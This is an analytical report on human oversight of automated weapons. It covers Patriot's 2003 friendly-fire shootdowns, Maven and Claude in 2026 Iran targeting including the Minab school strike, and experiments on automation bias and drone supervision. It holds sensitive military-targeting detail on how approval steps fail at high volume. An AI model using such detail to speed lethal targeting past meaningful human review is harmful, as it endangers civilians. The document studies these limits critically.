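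### How often Patriot engaged friendly aircraft

Different sources give different shares of friendly aircraft among Patriot's engagements, mainly because they disagree about whether to include the F-16.

| Source | Total | Friendly incidents in the total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley | 11 engagements | 2 shootdowns | 18% |
| *Machine Failing* | 12 engagements | 2 shootdowns and the F-16 | 25% |

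The Defense Science Board lists nine engagements of Iraqi missiles and three friendly-fire incidents, including the F-16, but gives no percentage. Hawley's figure better measures how often Patriot fired at the wrong target, because the battery in the F-16 incident did not fire. He calls all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", although the crew that hit the Tornado thought they were shooting at an anti-radiation missile.

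Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft during the 30 days of the campaign, a tiny number compared with the coalition's total of about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles engaged at about 4,000 to 1 and warned that, at that ratio, even very rare failures could lead to deaths.

Even a low error rate could make a large share of the missile symbols on a Patriot display friendly aircraft. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a CENTCOM count of 15 Iraqi missiles, nine destroyed and six that Patriot units left alone because of where they were going to land. If the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the 15 real ones, so roughly one missile symbol in five would be a friendly aircraft. At one sortie in 1,000, nearly three symbols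 in four would be friendly.

The real figure may have been worse, since Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks. Crews learned to dismiss many of them, but his sources said that the one that led to White's death looked more credible than any they had seen. Even if the software classifies nearly every flight correctly, a soldier would be wrong to assume that a missile symbol almost certainly marks a real missile.

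### Why the crews trusted the system

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The shootdowns had not surprised Hawley. He had warned of such failures in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

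Hawley thinks the Army trusted Patriot without understanding when the system was likely to be wrong. The engagement software was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army needed experienced operators for those cases, but after the Gulf War it had reduced its crews' experience and training. Much of the remaining training consisted of rote drills, which prepared soldiers to carry out a procedure quickly but gave them little practice in questioning a track.

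According to an internal Army report cited by Riggs, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. In Kuwait, a trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, could not make the system reproduce the false tracks for practice, so crews had to learn to recognise them while waiting for a real attack.

Hawley also thinks people are poorly suited to supervising automated systems. Operators find it hard to stay alert while watching a system that usually works, a problem that laboratory experiments have also examined. They lose track of the wider situation and need time to understand it again when something goes wrong. They get less practice at controlling engagements themselves, yet they must understand the system well enough to overrule it in an emergency. Hawley writes that an inadequately trained crew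 leaves the Army with "a de facto fully automated system", even with soldiers at the controls.

*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Army and Raytheon developed the software. They put off most testing with operators until the design was nearly complete, when changes were expensive. Testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or taught crews about it. According to the article, more experienced operators probably would not have made the system much safer, because they would still have had too little time and information to overrule it.

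The decision by one battery's officers to hold fire on 2 April is evidence against part of that claim, since they used information the system already provided to reject a false missile. But their battery was farther from the supposed missile and had more time, so their decision does not show that a better crew could have saved White. Hawley agrees that late testing was a serious fault. He describes training, personnel practices and design as parts of the same problem, which is more convincing than blaming any one of them.

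### What changed afterwards

Immediately after White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations in the field, barred batteries from engaging anything without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for seeking authorisation to be practical, and that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to intercept, so the coalition never learned what harm the restriction would have done. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar restrictions were still in force.

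The Defense Science Board regarded Patriot's missile defence as a substantial success but wanted operators to have more oversight and control of major system actions. It said this would require new software, displays and training. It called for repairs to Mode 4, which had performed "very poorly" in Iraq and in earlier exercises, and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also wanted Patriot better connected with other air-defence systems, because a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

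British officials also recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn its crew of every type of IFF failure. Either measure might have alerted the lost Tornado's crew to an IFF failure, and they could then have followed the existing procedure for returning without IFF.

The Army added another check on engagement decisions, began teaching operators to question the system's classifications, and included incidents like those of 2003 in training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. Similar errors still appeared in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events did not follow the script.

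Friendly fire from ground defences remains a danger. *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses* (Britzky, Regan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM said that Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones were attacking at the time and that the cause of the incident was under investigation. Its statement did not identify the weapon or its operating mode, so the incident is not evidence of another Patriot failure.

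### Would requiring approval have prevented the shootdowns?

A rule requiring the crew to approve each launch would probably not have prevented the Tornado shootdown. If the ministry's description is literally correct, the crew approved the launch. If the battery was in automatic mode, the rule would have left the decision to a crew trained to engage early, with a hostile symbol on the screen and no IFF reply. The British board listed eight contributory factors, and the lack of an approval step was not among them.

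A delay would have been more useful than an approval button, since the Tornado would probably have stopped looking like a missile. But waiting is dangerous if the missile is real, because it is flying towards the battery's own radar. Tighter classification criteria would have reduced the risk to friendly aircraft without exposing the crew to that danger.

In the F-16 case, an approval rule for Patriot would have made no difference because the battery did not fire. A rule requiring the pilot to check with a controller might have helped if the controller knew where the Patriot batteries were. But the check would also have left the pilot exposed for longer if the radar had belonged to the enemy.

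The case for requiring human approval of each attack is strongest for the F/A-18, at least on Hawley's account. Patriot could not fire from standby until someone readied the launchers, so in that limited sense a human was in the loop. But the tactical director did not know that readying the launchers would also approve the shot. If the system had required separate approval for that track, someone would have had to decide to attack it, and might have checked its speed first.

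If CENTCOM's account is right, separate approval would have helped much less. The operators believed the missile was real, and the command post ordered the launch. They would have needed a reason to doubt the track and enough time to act on that doubt, as the officers at the southern battery had.

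## Maven in the Iran war: approving targets at high volume

American planners had to prepare more than 1,000 targets for the first day of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They had much longer than the Patriot crews of 2003, who had to decide in seconds because a missile seemed to be coming at them. The planners did much of their work with the Maven Smart System, software that gathers intelligence, proposes targets and matches them with weapons. Maven is a decision-support system, and a person must order any strike on a target it proposes. That puts a human in the loop, but the person may have little time for each proposal and may know only what Maven displays.

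### From a sensor to a strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, partly because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analytics company Palantir took over. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an attack on a newly found target runs roughly as follows:

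1. Maven collects drone video, satellite images, radar data and intercepted signals and shows them on one map. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts can check the labels.
3. A user selects a box, and an algorithm ranks the available aircraft and weapons by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
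4. The user chooses one and orders the strike from the same screen.
5. Sensors record the result so that the user can assess the damage.

If the user does nothing at step 3 or 4, no strike follows. The labels from step 2 need checking because Maven identifies objects with only about 60 per cent accuracy, according to Pentagon data cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). That figure may not apply to the models CENTCOM used against Iran.

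Planners preparing a campaign use the slower joint targeting cycle, which starts from databases as well as live video. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), these databases hold thousands of possible targets and "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of different strikes. Maven speeds up at least some stages of the cycle.

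Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work had once involved eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the original cell. The Pentagon has not published how many people worked on targets in Iran, so the exercise figure cannot be assumed to apply there.

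Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS, and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

### What Claude adds

Palantir connects Maven to large language models through a separate layer of software. It announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks this way, and Claude had supplied Maven's language-model functions up to the Iran war. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon kept using Claude in the war despite its dispute with Anthropic because it had no replacement ready.

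Analysts can use a language model to query Maven in ordinary English, work through uploaded documents, look for patterns in thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. CSIS cites an unnamed intelligence official who credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

Accounts differ on how close Claude comes to choosing targets. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps the other parts of Maven work together and does not directly recommend targets. According to Military Times, Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Some of the disagreement may come from reporters treating Maven and Claude as one system. Hvylya, relaying The Washington Post, attributes target suggestions, coordinates and rankings to Maven "powered by" Claude, so it is unclear which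 tasks Claude itself performed.

The legal drafting would matter most. A lawyer has to look at the evidence to write a justification, but can approve a finished one without doing so. Claude's draft would also repeat any mistake in the record it drew on, and might make the mistake look like a considered conclusion.

Replacing Claude would not remove the risk of approving targets too quickly. Maven's object detection and data fusion are older than its language models, and a database can contain a wrong entry no matter which software reads it.

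### Why Directive 3000.09 fits Maven poorly

Directive 3000.09 classifies a weapon by who selects its targets, so a cruise missile that flies to coordinates an officer has approved needs no senior review, even if the officer only glanced at a software-ranked list before approving them.

Several of that review's checks would suit Maven well, especially monitoring for data changes that could cause failures, since an out-of-date building record is a data failure of this kind. But the review applies to autonomous weapons, and Maven is software that advises people who then use ordinary weapons.

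The directive's wording adds to the difficulty because it equates selecting a target with identifying one, and Maven's computer-vision models identify things. If an officer accepts the first fifty entries on a list ranked by software, the officer has selected them in the formal sense, though the software did most of the identifying. Tan similarly argues that none of the directive's categories clearly covers AI that plans and carries out several steps towards an attack. He argues that AI in the Iran war is already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon fires.

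An AI system that isn't a weapon can also cause a crisis by giving bad advice. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The directive would not have covered that system, even though boarding the ship could have led to a confrontation with China.

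### Where the figure of 1,000 targets comes from

On Sunday 1 March, CENTCOM released a fact sheet on the first 24 hours of the war. Defense One (2026) used it and other military statements to report that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, repeated the figure at a briefing on 2 March, according to Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. The military published the figure before anyone publicly linked it to AI.

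The Washington Post then reported that the military had used Maven and Claude to strike at that pace. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprinted the story on 6 March. According to Military Times, the Post said the software generated hundreds of coordinates in the first 24 hours, which helped the military hit more than 1,000 targets. Later versions of the story sometimes imply that AI chose all 1,000. CSIS also wrote that Maven helped, and that the total was ten times what had been possible before the system existed.

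Officials have confirmed that Maven played a large part in the campaign. In Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior officials describe using it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, said AI helped his planners do hours or days of work in seconds. He also said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. Cooper was clearly describing a human in the loop, but he did not say how many people held this authority or how long they spent on each target.

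### The arithmetic of approval

One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours without stopping would have about 86 seconds per target. Ten people working in parallel would have about 14 minutes per target.

The first day was unusually busy. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day up to 6 April, based on the total in CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

| People approving at the same time | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 340 a day |
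|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | about 4 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | about 3.5 hours |

If a careful review takes half an hour, reviewing 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work. That would occupy about 21 people for the full 24 hours, or about 42 people working 12-hour shifts. A large headquarters could find that many officers, but perhaps not that many with the authority to approve a strike.

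These figures are only a rough guide, because some approvals could have come before the day of the strikes. Caine said the attack followed "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against these targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. He also described hundreds of the targets as preplanned. If planners had approved 900 of the 1,000 before the war, a single officer would have had about 14 minutes for each of the other 100. A commander can also approve a whole list at once, and the time per target then means little unless the staff have already examined each entry.

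Early approval creates a different problem, because a building can change after planners put it on the target list. Even if they took all the time they needed and vetted it correctly years earlier, someone still has to check it again before the attack. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays reports that planners also added hundreds of locations to the list in the weeks before the war.

### The school in Minab

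At about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February, roughly an hour after the bombing began, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Bloomberg reported in September that the missiles were two American Tomahawks and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times published Bloomberg's investigation as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

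Other counts are higher. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gave at least 168, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave at least 175 in March. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although a preliminary internal review concluded by early March that American forces were probably to blame.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, speaking anonymously to Bloomberg, gave the fullest account of what went wrong. The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separating the two was built sometime between 2013 and 2016, and commercial satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database,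 which continued to list the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Before the war, staff fed that record into Maven with other potential targets, and the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but Maven reduced much of the work to minutes. Some at CENTCOM expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

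The military had also lost a separate check for civilians. In 2022 the Pentagon set up a programme to reduce civilian deaths, partly by mapping where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. CENTCOM's team for this work shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site. The investigators could not tell whether a review would have exposed the mistake, but it would have involved someone whose job was to look for civilians, and evidence of a school was visible in satellite images.

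The school would have survived if nobody had approved the strike, so the approval step worked as an in-the-loop control should. But the building would stay listed in the database as a military target until somebody corrected the entry, and an officer who relied on that entry would have had no reason to hesitate. More time would have helped only if the officer had used it to check another source, such as a recent photograph.

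Much about AI's role is still unknown. The public accounts do not identify who approved the target, how long they took or what images they saw. They also do not establish whether Claude ever processed the record, or whether people or software moved the site up to the first day. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). His view is consistent with the rest of the public record, but it was an opinion about an inquiry whose findings the Pentagon had not published.

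Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had maintained the outdated data. They are probably right about where the error began, but that does not rule out the investigators' account that other people relied on the software to catch such errors.

Cooper testified that the investigation was complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. Missiles nearby might have been a legitimate target, but planners would still have had a duty to check what the building was. The UN mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. Its report is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

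The Pentagon began its investigation in March, and officials said it had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Hegseth wanted to delay publication until after the midterms at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the department to hand over the findings. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian report drawing on The Atlantic, still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed.

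### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The shortest target reviews that insiders have described come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that marked people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, before authorising a strike. At that speed, one person could approve 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours.

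The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

Defense One says targeting tends to outpace verification even more in the Israeli military than in the American one. Israel's Lavender system, however, marked individual people, and 20 seconds is hardly enough to establish whether someone belongs to an armed group, whereas a glance at a current photograph might have been enough to recognise a playground in Minab. No public evidence shows that American officers reviewed targets in Iran as quickly as the officer in Gaza described.

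### What happens to the time that software saves

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, makes the best case for such software. Before it existed, he said, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that leaves about 18 minutes for analysis. If software halved the gathering time, an analyst would have more than five hours.

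A commander could then have the same number of targets examined 17 times as thoroughly, or ask for 17 times as many with no more scrutiny of each than before. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. This is possible, but its evidence is mostly about speed and staffing. In Iran, the administration demanded an overwhelming first day, and the officials who described the Minab inquiry said this order shortened the time for finalising targets. The military therefore used at least some of the saving to attack more targets sooner.

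In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of Project Maven in American strikes in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the technology had reduced it. An increase alone does not prove that AI caused the harm, since the number of strikes or the rules for approving them can change at the same time. But the finding does not support the claim that better software by itself makes strikes safer.

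Software can check targets as well as propose them. After Minab, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Such flags could make careful review feasible at high volume. If the software flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and each took half an hour to investigate, the work would take 25 hours, or a little over eight hours for three officers.

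The benefit would depend on what a flag does. If Maven removed a flagged target from the list until somebody verified it again, the target would not be attacked while officers were too busy to check it. If Maven only displayed a warning, a busy officer could still approve the target. Officers might also look less closely at the 950 targets without a flag, assuming that the software had checked them. Some of CENTCOM's staff already assumed this before Minab, when Maven had no such check.

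## Experiments on people who approve and people who supervise

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they act on a machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

People can also trust a machine too little, rejecting its advice even when it is likely to be better than their own judgment. This tendency is called algorithm aversion. A crew that dismisses a correct missile warning may die, so a fair test of human control has to count how often people reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice.

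### Approving or rejecting a machine's advice

Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that receives requests for senior review, has also studied these mistakes experimentally. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, about as long as a ship's crew might have to decide about a fast sea-skimming missile.

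Respondents gave an answer, received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right. In some rounds, respondents received no advice.

People changed their answers after 23 per cent of the recommendations. How readily they followed the AI varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people with the least, 25 per cent for people nearer the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make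 soldiers more likely to defer to it than no course would.

Self-confidence also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because about half the advice was right. Respondents got 53 per cent of the practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. Knowledge of AI explained very little of the differences between respondents' choices. The experiment is better evidence about who defers to a machine than about how many wrong targets an officer would approve.

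*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured the damage from bad advice more directly. The researchers ran a simulated drone campaign with 135 people in a laboratory and another with 423 people online. In each round, participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

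| Result | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions on whether to kill reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After the robot disagreed, the online participants were less accurate than chance. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, and the experimenters had reminded them that errors could kill children. The online participants still rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Those who changed their answers to match the robot's had usually been less sure at first than those who kept theirs.

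The gap between these reversal rates and the 23 per cent in the aircraft experiment is smaller than it looks, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed, while Horowitz and Kahn counted every recommendation. If half of the recommendations in the aircraft experiment contradicted the respondent, and respondents rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they changed their answers in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements.

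Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce real drone targeting. Their participants could not look at the marked image again and were not told whether earlier answers had been right, so they had little chance to discover that the robot was useless. They were also civilians doing a task designed to make them unsure. The result is most relevant to an operator who has glimpsed a track on a screen and has no time to check it. An officer with a recent photograph of the target and half an hour to study it should do better.

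### West Point cadets

A later experiment used participants who more closely resembled serving officers. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages understate the risk of following wrong advice when it is given, because the totals include trials in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues then looked only at wrong advice, adjusted for differences between the groups, and estimated the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent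 for the public.

They also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure may be too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the respondent's first answer. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 1,560 trials with AI advice, and the analysis covers about as many (1,592). If trials with agreement were included, a cadet who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice, and real aversion would be much rarer.

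The comparison between cadets and the public on wrong advice is more reliable, but the reason for the difference is unclear. Cadets knew more about AI and got 77 per cent right in practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The statistical adjustment covers both differences, but it cannot cover the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common, or the motivation of cadets who volunteered for a little course credit. Kahn and colleagues think military training helps but acknowledge that their experiment cannot prove it.

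Cadets paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from an adviser described as thoroughly tested and 4.6 per cent from one described as still in testing, while the public treated the two almost alike. Giving more weight to a well-tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the descriptions had no connection with accuracy. An officer who trusts a system because it has passed its tests is relying on the testers to have found its faults.

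Cadets are also younger and less experienced than the people who approve strikes. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and with mid-career and late-career officers, who might be either more or less prone to automation bias than cadets.

None of these three experiments used the kind of advice a language model can give, such as a written argument for attacking a particular building. *Robots in the moral loop* examined more complicated advice by comparing a robot adviser with a human one in a military moral dilemma. People who heard from the robot often doubted its moral understanding, and none of them mentioned following it blindly. This is some evidence that people defer less to machines on moral questions than on identification. However, people are bad at judging how much they defer, and few would admit to obeying a computer without thinking.

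The wording of advice may also matter. In the target-identification experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an automated teammate reported either what it thought a target was or that it had marked the target as friendly or hostile. Participants distrusted it most when it offered an opinion. This may be because "I think" prompts people to ask why, while a label already on the screen, like Maven's yellow boxes, looks like a fact.

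### Monitoring automation and taking over from it

A person on the loop may have nothing to do for hours and then have seconds to understand a failure. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies human experts' rules, and then made the program fail. People with poor situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure, because they had a weak grasp of what was happening and what was likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris concluded that these people probably lost awareness because they went from working through the problem to passively receiving the program's answers.

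Other experiments have found a similar trade-off, though not all of them agree. Human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on different degrees of automation. People generally performed better with more automation as long as it worked (the average rank correlation was 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1). When the automation broke down and they had to take over, people who had relied on more of it generally did worse (the correlation was −0.34 across nine experiments).

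*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored whether intermediate levels of automation could avoid the trade-off between normal performance and recovery by keeping the operator involved. In the combined results, each increase in automation tended to improve normal performance and worsen recovery, which does not support a simple rule that a middle level is best.

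The worst losses seemed to occur when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. Among experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation between the level of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That figure appears to come from only two experiments, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect, but it fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation that people who have to choose an action themselves must keep thinking about the situation.

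In air defence, a system that marks a track as a probable missile helps the operator understand the situation, while a system that recommends a launch chooses the action. An operator who presses "approve" on that recommendation is in the loop, but may have thought little more about it than a supervisor who lets the launch go ahead. The evidence on takeover therefore supports giving people a real choice much more than it supports adding an approval button at the end of an automated process.

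Giving a supervisor other work makes the problem worse. A review of driving research, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), found that drivers using automation who turned to other tasks had poorer situation awareness than people driving manually. Drivers of highly automated cars are more tempted to do this because they no longer have to watch the road all the time. A commander who saves staff by giving a second job to the person watching an automatic gun could create the same danger.

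Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces, which they regard as essentially unpredictable. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts in realistic simulations. Their doubt is reasonable if the aim is to calculate how many seconds a missile crew will need. It does less to weaken the general finding that people lose awareness, because Hawley described the same loss among Patriot crews.

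### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Drones may need only occasional attention, which makes it tempting to give one operator a whole group. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can control effectively. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood proposed an equation for it based on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to deal with the robot.

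**Vehicles per operator = NT/IT + 1**

Suppose a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of an operator's attention. During those 60 seconds, the operator can attend to four other drones for 15 seconds each. The formula gives 60/15 + 1, or five drones.

This assumes that drones never need help at the same time and that the operator always turns to the right one at once. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) describes a more cautious version that adds waiting time (WT). A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help.

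**Vehicles per operator = NT/(IT + WT) + 1**

If each drone waits an average of 15 seconds, the number of drones one operator can manage falls to 60/(15 + 15) + 1, or three. In practice, waiting time also grows with the size of the group, because more drones are more likely to need help at the same moment. Adding a fourth drone may therefore make all of them wait longer.

The estimate is even more sensitive to how carefully the operator checks each decision. If judging a possible target takes 60 seconds instead of 15, the formula gives only two drones, even with no waiting. Nehme and Cummings also note that neither version measures how well the whole mission goes. An operator could keep every drone busy and still attack the wrong targets.

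If the drones are armed, adding more of them slows attacks when a human is in the loop, and a target may escape while a drone waits for approval. When a human is on the loop, the attacks go ahead with less oversight.

NASA researchers report that controlling several uncrewed aircraft considerably increases workload and reduces situation awareness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, nevertheless tested much larger groups in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) examined whether one commander could manage a swarm of different kinds of robots performing tasks in real surroundings.

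*The Engineer's 100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* describes field exercises at military training sites, the last of which involved more than 100 vehicles. The commander selected a "play", a high-level instruction for the swarm, and could make minor adjustments to it, rather than steering each vehicle. Commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the commanders' estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they still completed their missions.

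The trials are consistent with the fan-out formula, because a play lets the commander direct a group of vehicles in one interaction. If the commander spent 15 seconds on each of 100 vehicles in turn, every vehicle would have to work alone for nearly 25 minutes. If one play directed 25 vehicles, the commander would have four groups to look after, fewer than the five that the formula allows with no waiting. Adams also told IEEE Spectrum that the earlier research had focused on ground robots, which face kerbs and other obstacles that aircraft seldom meet.

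*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how one OFFSET team divided the work among a swarm commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who monitored the swarm's health, a field operations officer and support staff. The commander planned the mission and followed its progress but did not command the swarm directly. "One person controls 100 robots" therefore accurately describes some decisions in OFFSET, but not all the human work.

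Completing a mission with brief periods of overload is encouraging for a search of a town but much less reassuring for a strike, because a fast swarm could make all its attacks during a few minutes of overload. The workload results do not show how often a commander would notice that one vehicle out of 100 had picked the wrong target.

### How many wrong recommendations get through

Even a good reviewer can let through many errors when there are enough recommendations. Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 5 per cent of them, or 50, are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the errors, they still approve 25 wrong targets.

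Halving either the software's error rate or the share of errors that people miss would halve the number to about 12 or 13. But the two are connected. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If better software cut the errors from 50 to 30, but reviewers became so trusting that they caught only 10 per cent of them, 27 would get through, slightly more than with the original software.

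A second reviewer helps only if they can see something the first one missed. If two people each caught half of the errors independently, 12 or 13 of the original 50 would get through. If both read the same outdated database entry, the second might catch none of the errors the first missed, and 25 would still get through. The Patriot operators who confirmed one another's false missile track had this problem.

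Reviewers who become more suspicious will also reject good recommendations. If they rejected one in ten of the 950 correct targets, they would wrongly reject 95. Officers in a planned campaign could check those targets again the next day, but in missile defence each one might be a missile that hits the base.

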